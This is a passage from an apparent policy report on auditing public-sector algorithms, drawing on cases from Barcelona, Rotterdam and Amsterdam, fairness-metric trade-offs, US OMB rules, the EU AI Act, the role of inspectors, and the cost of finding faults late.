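- The audit reports that 24 per cent of records lack gender, but it also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women. That would leave less than 4 per cent of the 497,000 entries without a gender. Both figures could be right if the first counts people.
- Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89 per cent, but their rate was below 9.5 per cent in all three salary bands. The salary comparison must therefore omit many entries with higher rates, perhaps for jobs with no stated salary.
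- The audit gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077 per cent. A single success would need about 1,300 entries to produce a rate that low.

These discrepancies don't overturn the main finding on shortlisting, but the agency should check the affected figures before acting on them. The significance tests may also overstate the evidence, because repeated entries for the same person aren't independent.

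Galdón-Clavell, who works for Eticas.ai, recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators. Eticas.ai sells AI audits and could benefit from that advice, although an EU research project funded this audit. The advice still makes sense because the gap changed so much in five years. Barcelona Activa could do the basic monitoring itself by recording searches and comparing shortlisting rates every few months.

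An auditor could isolate the software's effect by rerunning saved searches on copies of profiles that differ only in sex or age. The auditor could also give several analysts the same search results, without telling them one another's choices, to see how much shortlists depend on the analyst.

Missing data on sex or ethnic background needn't prevent an audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of an algorithm that scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023. The auditors used totals on country of birth and origin from the national statistics office, so they could compare groups without seeing each student's background. They found that the algorithm put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage.

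### Rotterdam: testing the model directly

In Rotterdam, journalists could test the software directly but knew much less about the outcomes. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, the data used to train it.

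The journalists made two copies of the training data. They set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and left the model's other 314 inputs unchanged. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the high-risk threshold. Only sex differed between the copies, so the model must have produced this difference. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold as those with good Dutch. A profile combining the traits of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed it as one of a single Dutch man.

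This method isolates the model's effect much better than the Barcelona data can, but some of the invented people may be unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child. It also can't show which group the model wrongly flagged more often, because Rotterdam wouldn't say which people in the training data had broken the rules. According to the city's evaluation, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. Random checks found a breach, deliberate or not, in about 21 per cent of cases. If the 50 per cent refers to that hit rate, the model would have found breaches in about 32 per cent of cases, and roughly two-thirds of the people it selected would not have broken any rules.

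Some of the bias could have come from earlier human decisions. The inputs included caseworkers' opinions of recipients, including comments on their appearance. The training data came from past investigations, some of which followed anonymous tips or targeted particular groups, so the data had the selective-labels problem. Age was the model's most influential input, but the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city had written code to check whether the model over-selected certain groups, but confirmed that it hadn't used the code.

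The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had examined the wider process in 2021. In its report, *gekleurde technologie*, the office criticised the lack of clear responsibility for the model and found that nobody could trace how staff had made ethical choices about it. Recipients couldn't properly see what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The office also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for something else and bias the results. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations and paused the model that year, two years before the journalists published their results.

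*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have found the biases before launch by examining the model's categories. That seems right for obvious warning signs such as sex and language. But a list of inputs can't show how strongly each one affects the score, so somebody still had to run the model to measure that.

### Amsterdam: a fairer model that failed in service

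Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications for possible errors. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, which did not include sex, nationality or age, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

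Before using Smart Check in real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for applicants. The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' selections and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. An audit of Smart Check alone could not have shown whether replacing the caseworkers would make things better or worse.

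Developers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to cases in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. In tests, this nearly eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups.

The improvement didn't last in the 2023 live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding errors. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men, according to a separate analysis by Lighthouse Reports. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €535,000, and went back to selection by caseworkers, which it had also found to be biased.

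The model probably flagged too many people because more than half the cases in its training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain and may partly be chance. If there were 800 women and 800 men, for example, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22 per cent figure.

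It is also unclear how well the pilot compared the two methods. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which prevented a direct comparison. The pilot would have given a clearer answer if applications had been randomly assigned to either the model or caseworkers, and experts had then checked samples from both groups.

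The journalists never saw individual applicants' data. The city ran the tests they designed and returned totals, which protected privacy but meant the journalists had to trust the city. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An agency that wants others to check its work should therefore keep the exact data and code behind each published figure. It should also update its public claims. The Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

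### Choosing a fairness measure before seeing the results

Amsterdam had decided in advance to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
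| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but by the fourth, which describes the same decisions, its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants.

They disagree because the groups' base rates differed. The percentages imply that investigators considered about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Those judgements may have been biased, since the city admitted that they were partly subjective.

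Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applicants, with 500 cases worth investigating in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, a model flags 80 per cent of those cases and 10 per cent of the others. The first group gets 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so 11 per cent of its flags are wrong. The second gets 160 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so 33 per cent are wrong. The model has the same error rates for both groups, but a flag is three times as likely to be wrong in the second. When groups differ in how many cases are worth investigating, an imperfect model generally can't equalise both the error rates and the share of flags that are wrong, although a developer may still be able to improve a poor model on several measures at once.

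The same arithmetic underlies the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found a false positive rate almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, while the developer defended the tool by arguing that a given score meant the same thing in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a single auditing tool that could support both claims.

An agency should define what counts as an error and choose its fairness measure before the audit. It should write down which harm matters most, which groups and stages it will compare, and what result would make it change or stop the system. For fraud checks, Amsterdam's focus on wrongful investigations was reasonable because an investigation can delay payments and bring officials into someone's home. For job matching, the main harm may be missing out on a vacancy, so an auditor should compare how often equally qualified candidates from different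 groups reach the shortlist.

The auditor can still report other measures, but should separate the planned comparisons from any added later, especially when there are many subgroups. If an auditor tests 20 sectors at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about one will appear unequal by chance even when none is. The Barcelona audit found significant changes in women's share between matching and shortlisting in five of 20 sectors, more than chance would normally produce. An auditor could test those five again on the next year's entries to see which changes were real.

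## Who must monitor, who may inspect and who answers for errors

An agency can choose a sensible fairness measure and still never apply it, unless someone has a duty to run the test and someone else has the power to see the result. Those duties change when a system goes into service. Before release, a developer judges a product for many possible users, and may reasonably decide that an assistant that misstates 2 per cent of the facts in a test is good enough to sell with a warning. After deployment, a public body answers for particular decisions. If a claimant loses her benefits because of a false figure, she only has to show that the figure was false, and the public body cannot defend the decision by citing an overall accuracy of 98 per cent.

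An agency that uses an AI system is subject to several areas of law, and the details differ by country. Under administrative law, it must base its decisions on relevant facts, usually give reasons, and let people appeal. Equality law forbids it to discriminate, in many cases even unintentionally. In the European Union, data protection law requires it to keep personal data accurate and restricts decisions made solely by a machine. The agency still has these duties when the vendor's test results are good.

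### One wrong decision and three organisations

Take the woman who lost her benefits because the office believed she worked 21 hours a week instead of 12. Suppose the log shows that the AI assistant swapped the digits. A vendor built the assistant on another company's model and sold it to the office.

| | What it controls | What it knows | What others can make it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Whether to use the assistant, on which claims, and how much time staff have to check | What the form said, what the caseworker did and how the appeal ended | A tribunal can order it to change the decision, and auditors can demand its records |
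| Vendor | The assistant's instructions, filters and screens, and the choice of model | Its own settings, and faults that other customers have reported | Mainly what its contract requires, plus its duties under data protection law |
| Model provider | The model's training and updates | How it trained and tested the model, but probably nothing about this claim | Very little at the agency's request, because its contract is with the vendor |

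The woman appeals against the agency's decision, so the agency has to correct it and can't send her to the vendor. The agency also controlled the check that should have caught the error, and could have put the form on the same screen as the summary. The vendor can change the instructions, and the model provider can make the model better at copying numbers, but neither can restore her payments.

Finding the other people affected is the job most likely to go undone. The vendor may know which version swapped digits, but only the agency knows which claims that version summarised. If neither asks the other, only the woman who appealed will get her money back.

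Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies need enforceable accountability for their vendors' AI as well as their own. The English Court of Appeal had already applied much the same principle in 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The force had used live facial recognition software, and the manufacturer wouldn't reveal details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the force had its own equality duty and couldn't delegate it. The force had breached that duty by never checking, either directly or through someone independent, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

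The company that produces a score sometimes has duties to the person scored, too. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores banks use to decide on loans. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. SCHUFA scored people on its own account, so a vendor that scores claimants on a government agency's instructions is in a different legal position. But the ruling makes it harder for an agency to argue that a score is only advice because a caseworker approves the decision afterwards.

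### The US rules for high-impact uses

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept many of its safeguards. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like civil rights, health, safety or access to government services.

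Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact. One covers most benefits work, including eligibility decisions, fraud detection and penalties. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A use can still be high-impact if a human oversees it.

However, the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. This is a serious gap, because Michigan's MiDAS made tens of thousands of false fraud findings using simple rules. The memorandum would not have applied to MiDAS, which was a state system, but it would not cover a federal copy either.

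Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce the risks | What counts as a pass |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely effects, costs and schedule for reassessment, and have an official sign to accept the risk | How much risk is acceptable |
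| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review the system to detect harm and changes in the system, its data or its use | How often to test, and what is feasible |
| Training | Train and assess staff on the particular system | How often to repeat the training |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | How long a person spends on a case |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | When an appeal is appropriate |
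| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | When and how to ask |

An agency can therefore complete all seven without estimating its error rate on a random sample of cases. The impact assessment comes closest to an audit, because a reviewer who didn't help develop the system must look for gaps. But the reviewer works for the same agency and can't veto the system. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments but can sign despite any objections in them.

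An agency must test an AI system even if the vendor keeps the code, model or data secret. It must either query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test cases and obtain the results. The first method is safer because the vendor doesn't assess its own system. An agency that has to use the second should withhold the correct answers from the vendor and score the results itself.

Human oversight may be the hardest practice to sustain. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called it untenable because of staff cuts, Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. Human oversight is a minimum practice only for high-impact uses, so a department short of reviewers could stop checking meeting summaries and keep its people for decisions about food assistance. If it doesn't have enough reviewers even for those, it needs to use the system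 for fewer cases or stop using it.

#### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

An agency can legally keep using an AI system without following a required practice if its chief AI officer waives that practice for the system. The officer must first decide in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still justified. The agency must also publish a summary, unless the law or government policy prevents it.

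A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt in or out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for a trial to find out whether a tool works. It is riskier when the pilot decides real claims, because a wrong refusal harms a claimant as much in a pilot as in full use. An auditor should check the end date and the number of cases, since a pilot that has grown for two years probably no longer counts as limited.

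Claimants can't use the memorandum to challenge any of this, because OMB states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. They can still rely on ordinary appeal rights and anti-discrimination law. OMB and the agency itself are responsible for enforcing the minimum practices.

### What agencies reported after the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the position soon after 3 April. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their replies with the inventories they had posted. These are some of the results:

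| Agency | What it reported | What had changed or was unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Nine completed compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses | It moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | One high-impact use, which removes personal information from text | It said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with safeguards in place | The monitoring protocol was still in progress, and nobody had completed the independent review |
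| State | Some practices in place for two high-impact uses | Neither entry described an appeal process, and a third use had been retired |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One deployed high-impact use | That use didn't yet meet every requirement, and EPA had reclassified a records management system |
| Energy | No reply | It had reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft Copilot tools at a laboratory |
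| General Services Administration | No use ended for non-compliance | Its inventory didn't give risk levels |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security (DHS), and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether these departments had followed the minimum practices, since an agency can do so without updating its website. These departments have some of the most sensitive uses of AI in government. DHS, for example, was using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database.

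DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. The shutdown might explain a late web page, but it is a poor excuse for missing safeguards, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year and about similar requirements since March 2024. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had still failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

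VA's record looks the best, although a completed field shows only that someone entered text in it. The 90 uses also didn't include the chat tools that VA's clinicians use, because VA hadn't treated those as high-impact.

FedScoop doesn't report why VA withdrew each of the four uses. If the deadline made staff stop using tools that nobody had properly tested, this could be the most encouraging result in the survey. But moving an entry to "pre-deployment" is also a way to exempt it. Usage logs would show whether staff stopped using the tools.

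### Agencies that classify their own systems

An official who keeps a use in the high-impact category must follow seven practices, needs a signed acceptance of the risk and may be ordered to switch the system off. Taking the use out of the category requires only one written explanation, or none if the use was never in a presumed category. This is much less work for the official, but the drawbacks fall mainly on people who have no part in the choice.

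The chief AI officer must promote AI adoption across the agency while also maintaining the inventory, overseeing compliance and deciding on waivers. One person can do all of this honestly, but an officer judged on how quickly the agency adopts AI has a reason to accept a convenient explanation. OMB sees the explanations for presumed categories only if it asks for them, though agencies are also supposed to publish summaries.

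An agency may have good reasons to reclassify a use. Staff may have labelled it high-impact out of caution before anyone had looked closely, or the agency may have narrowed what the tool does. A tool can also work in a sensitive area without its output being a principal basis for any decision. Energy's Copilot tools are probably an example, if laboratory staff use them to write emails and summarise documents. FedScoop reported in January that the Treasury had rated only one of at least 16 IRS uses involving IT as high-impact, which is plausible because most IT support tools aren't used to decide anything about a taxpayer.

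A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify because one employee may ask it to shorten a memo and another may ask it whether to believe a claimant. The agency could either block the second use or list it separately as high-impact.

An auditor who finds that an agency has reclassified a system should first ask what changed. If the system now does something less important, there should be a new procedure or a change in permissions. If only the label changed, the auditor needs evidence of how much the output influences decisions. The agency's policy isn't enough, since nearly every policy describes AI as supporting human judgement.

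The agency can measure how much the output influences decisions by hiding it in some cases. Suppose it takes 1,000 claims with a high risk score and shows caseworkers the score for a random 500. They refuse 30 per cent of the claims when they can see the score and 12 per cent when they can't. The gap of 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five, means that the score accounts for more than half of the refusals in the first group. It would be very hard to argue that such a score is not a principal basis for the decisions. The experiment can't show which refusals were right, so the agency still needs experts to check a sample.

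Waivers are better for accountability than reclassifications, though they get more suspicion. A waived requirement stays in the inventory with a reason, a responsible official and a yearly review, while a reclassified use is no longer subject to the safeguards. FedScoop found very few waivers. In one case, Energy's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, even though the inventory listed the tool as not high-impact and it therefore didn't need a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers may become more common and are worth watching. An increase could be good if agencies were using waivers in place of doubtful reclassifications.

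OMB could reduce the incentive to label systems "not high-impact" by having someone outside the chief AI officer's office review a random sample of those decisions each year. An inspector general could do this review without waiting for new rules. Even 20 cases would probably show whether the explanations made sense.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers and deployers. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system. In the benefits example, the provider would usually be the vendor, and the deployer is the agency. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The category also includes recruitment tools and some police systems. The Act's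 preamble says that AI used by tax authorities in administrative proceedings shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement AI, so many tools for selecting tax returns may fall outside the high-risk category.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Such incidents can include breaches of fundamental rights as well as physical injuries.

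The agency must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and most must register their use in an EU database. The agency must tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and they can ask for an explanation of its role if the decision significantly affects them. A US claimant has no comparable right under M-25-21.

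Agencies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. This may be too short for benefits work. The woman in the earlier example appealed after six months, and by then an office that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence. Other laws may require agencies to keep logs longer, and an agency can choose to keep them until its appeal deadline has passed if data protection law allows it.

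An agency can also become a provider without meaning to. If it takes a general-purpose assistant that isn't high-risk and changes its intended purpose to judging eligibility for benefits, the agency assumes the provider's duties for that system. The original vendor no longer counts as the provider of the system in its new use. The model provider has separate duties, including giving documentation to companies, such as the vendor, that build the model into their own products. The agency isn't automatically entitled to those documents.

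Providers partly decide how their own systems are classified, as agencies do in the United States. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but it must document this assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as one that scores them for fraud risk.

#### The dates for public bodies

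The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and recruitment. Systems already in service by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

An agency that starts using a benefits system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply. Some delay is reasonable, since an old system may lack the logs or documents the Act requires. But the rule gives agencies a reason to launch before the deadline and grants the longest grace period to systems already affecting people. Data protection law and the Act's bans on certain practices apply in the meantime.

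The penalties are also uncertain, because each EU country can decide how far its public authorities can be fined under the Act. A fine on a benefits office comes out of public money, so an order to correct the system may do more good.

### What inspectors can see and what they can compel

These rules depend on someone checking whether agencies follow them. The table compares five kinds of inspector. The second is modelled on US inspectors general and the third on typical national audit offices.

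| Inspector | What they can see | What they can compel | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inside the agency | The live system, its records and the staff who use it | Usually only that managers read their objections | They work for the organisation that chose the system |
| Inspector general | The agency's records, and documents from contractors by subpoena | Access to evidence | They can recommend changes but not order them |
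| National audit office | Agencies' records across the government | Access to evidence | They also rely on recommendations, and cover few systems in depth |
| Court | Evidence relevant to a dispute, sometimes including a vendor's secrets | Disclosure, a new decision or compensation | Someone has to bring a case first |
| Outside researcher | Published documents, answers to their own queries and records they can obtain by request | Only what freedom of information law allows | Agencies can refuse, delay or remove important details |

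Only internal reviewers can reliably examine a system before launch. Inspectors general and audit offices see much more than the public does, including uses that agencies leave out of their published inventories. Courts can issue binding orders, but people accused of fraud through MiDAS waited years for one. Outside researchers have the least power, but they have found some of the worst faults, partly because they could investigate questions that agencies would have preferred to avoid.

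In a 2025 case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce an automated result about them. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

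These inspectors can examine only the records that agencies keep. In August 2026, the US National Archives issued guidance on when agencies should preserve AI-related material. There is no "one size fits all" approach, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). Preserving every trivial request, such as one for a synonym, would be wasteful. But for systems that affect decisions, an agency should decide what to keep before an inspector asks for it.

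#### From GAO's framework to the IRS review

US auditors have had a method for this work since 2021, when GAO published its AI accountability framework. It gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to follow on governance, data, performance and monitoring. The framework is useful mainly because it tells auditors to ask for evidence of each step rather than accept an official's assurance.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) conducts audits, inspections and evaluations, and investigations, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). On 28 September 2026, it published a review of high-impact models at the IRS, based on documents and interviews with programme managers and data scientists. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that IRS managers said they had checked whether the data for their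 AI uses was suitable. But of the five cases TIGTA examined, one had documents describing the tests and four had no testing documents.

Five cases show that an assurance from management couldn't replace the documents, though they are far too few to estimate how common the problem is across the IRS. Without the documents, a new employee couldn't repeat the checks and an auditor couldn't judge them, although this doesn't prove that the data was bad. Officials acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they hadn't made it a priority.

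TIGTA also recommended that the IRS follow OMB's risk management requirements. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had not assessed the risks of some of its uses. The IRS agreed with the recommendations and said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, about seven months after the deadline. Under M-25-21, an agency without a completed assessment should have obtained a waiver or stopped using the system. TIGTA could report this but had no power to shut down a system.

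#### Defence and Virginia

GAO found a different problem in its October 2026 review of the US Defense Department. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 reported uses of AI as of February. A central AI office writes the guidance on responsible use, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. A 2022 plan assigned 64 lines of effort across the department.

Dividing the work this way makes sense in such a large organisation, since a central office can't supervise every project. But it also makes it easy for each side to assume the other is dealing with a problem. GAO recommended that the central office define who does what in the forum where officials discuss these issues and how often the forum meets, and called for action on staffing needs. The central office had lost some seniority in August 2025, when it began reporting to an under secretary instead of directly to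 the deputy secretary.

GAO then asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. An audit office can do little more when an agency doesn't act, because it can't pass a law or attach conditions to a budget, as Congress can.

The mandate for an AI study by the Virginia legislature's watchdog, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), included identifying a structure for "continuing rigorous oversight" of AI as it changes (JLARC, 2026). The commission reported in October 2026 that state government was falling short in AI oversight. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reported that the state had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk. *JLARC report* (Palmer, 2026) described a call for risk-based criteria and timely updates.

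JLARC's *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025) describes a task force that advises on standards and pilots. VITA serves 65 executive branch agencies. ODGA's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a template from Virginia's data governance office, tells agencies to complete an assessment before buying or deploying certain systems and to repeat it every year for high-risk ones. The annual assessment is of little use, however, if agencies don't know how to decide which systems are high-risk.

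The commission had warned about gaps in the state's AI registry almost a year earlier, when agencies were already frustrated with it (Virginia Mercury, *Virginia's artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows*, 2025). It also suggested that AI could reduce errors in food assistance (Scott, *JLARC*, 2026). An agency would need to know its present error rate to tell whether AI had reduced errors.

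Other states have appointed officials to oversee AI, but many of these officials lack staff, funding and authority, according to a survey by the association of state chief information officers reported in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). An official who can't demand a test or delay a launch will probably do little more than keep a list of systems.

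#### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined algorithms that were already in use and published the results in May 2022 as *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. It tested each against the same basic requirements for governance, data and the model, privacy, and IT security. Three met them all. The other six had weaknesses that exposed the government to risks such as poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

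The result shows that an audit office can apply one set of criteria to very different systems and name the agencies that fall short. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms were deficient, because the auditors chose the nine they examined. Three of the algorithms met the criteria, which makes it harder for other agencies to argue that the requirements are unrealistic.

Two of the weaker systems belonged to the government's migration directorate and the office that manages identity data. Both agencies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. An agency can avoid this by writing down, before the system handles its first real case, who will correct a wrong decision, who will look for others like it, and who will repair the system.

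## What late audits cost, and what an agency can still change

Once an agency has decided who will correct errors, somebody has to pay for the work. Agencies usually budget for buying or building a system and testing it once. Later costs are harder to predict, and some fall on people who had no part in the decision to use the system.

### Who pays before and after launch

| Cost | Before launch | After launch |
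|---|---|---|
| One-off testing | The vendor tests its product, and the agency tests it on closed cases | The agency, each time the system or the law changes |
| Recurring review of cases | Nobody, except during a trial | The agency, every month |
| Data storage | The agency, for a small set of test cases | The agency, directly or through the vendor's fees, and the cost grows with the caseload |
| Skilled staff | The agency's project budget | The agency's running costs, in competition with front-line work |
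| Vendor fees | The agency, which can still make access for testing part of the price | The agency, which now depends on the vendor and has less power to bargain |
| Interrupted service | Nobody, because the old process is still running | The public, who wait, and staff, who do the work by hand |
| Correcting past decisions | Nobody | The agency pays for the review, but the people affected bear the loss until it finds them |

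The last two costs arise only once the system handles real cases, and they fall more heavily on the public than the others do. A claimant who waits six months for an office to restore her benefits has to pay her rent some other way.

Even a large agency may not know what it spends on AI. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the March review that found the gaps in the IRS inventory, also cites an IRS estimate that the agency's IT unit and its research and statistics unit together spent over $58 million on AI in fiscal year 2024. A year later, the research unit estimated that it spent over $28 million in 2025 and expected to spend another $32 million in 2026. The IT unit didn't update its figure, so the totals for those years are unknown.

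The estimates left out ongoing maintenance and some staff costs. The IRS thought those staff costs could add more than 30 per cent, which would bring the 2024 figure to over $75 million. The estimates also don't show how much of the money was spent on checking whether the systems work.

The IRS relies on its examiners to show whether a model picks the right tax returns, so some of the cost of checking the model falls on a different budget. In May 2025 an official in the research unit told GAO that the team couldn't validate a new AI use because there weren't enough staff to collect the examination results. The unit had also lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, and the IRS workforce had shrunk by more than a quarter, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. An agency that cuts examiners to save money may therefore also lose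 the results it needs to check its models.

Agencies can buy some monitoring software off the shelf. Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market of commercial and free tools, but warn that tools built for ordinary software and older machine learning cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. An agency with a tool that tracks response times, for example, would still have to pay an expert to read claims.

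### The price of finding a fault late

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Each human review of a case costs $40. When the agency finds the fault, it rechecks every decision the system has made.

| | Found after 18 months | Found after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 3,600 | 400 |
| Cost of rechecking them all | $7.2 million | $0.8 million |

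Checking a random 400 cases a month would cost $16,000 a month, or $288,000 over 18 months. Reviewers would find about eight errors in the first month and 16 by the end of the second. That would be enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 1 to 3 per cent, and perhaps to notice that the errors have a common cause. Even with all 18 months of checks, the agency would spend about $1.1 million in total, compared with $7.2 million if it found the fault late, and it would avoid 3,200 wrong decisions.

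The example makes several assumptions:

- The fault is present from the first day, causes all the errors and stays at the same rate.
- The monthly checks reveal it within two months, and the agency stops it at once.
- A $40 review always gives the right answer.
- The agency can't tell which cases the fault affected, so it has to recheck them all.
- There are no costs for repairs, lawyers or compensation.

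Including compensation would raise the cost of late discovery further, but assuming that every case must be rechecked may overstate it. If the agency could tell from the operating log that the fault affected only handwritten forms, and these made up 15 per cent of claims, the late recheck would cover 27,000 cases and cost about $1.1 million. Good records can therefore save almost as much as early detection, though they don't help the 3,600 people who have already had a wrong decision.

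The monthly checks cost $288,000, and early detection saves $6.4 million in rechecking. The checks therefore pay for themselves if there is at least a 4.5 per cent chance that a fault like this would otherwise run for 18 months. That threshold seems low for a system that decides benefit claims, although most of the $288,000 is wasted if the system turns out to be sound.

Late discovery also makes it tempting to leave past decisions uncorrected. With 2 per cent of decisions wrong, reviewers have to read 50 cases on average to find one error, which costs $2,000. If the average error cost a claimant $300, an official could easily conclude that a full review isn't worth the money. A review after two months costs just as much per error, but an agency can find $0.8 million in its budget much more easily than $7.2 million.

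### Why a finding may change little

Some decisions that cause trouble come before the agency signs a contract. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an organisation often deploys a system for which others have already made many important choices, and that the effects of early choices may show only in use. By the time an auditor sees those effects, the agency may have several reasons not to change the system.

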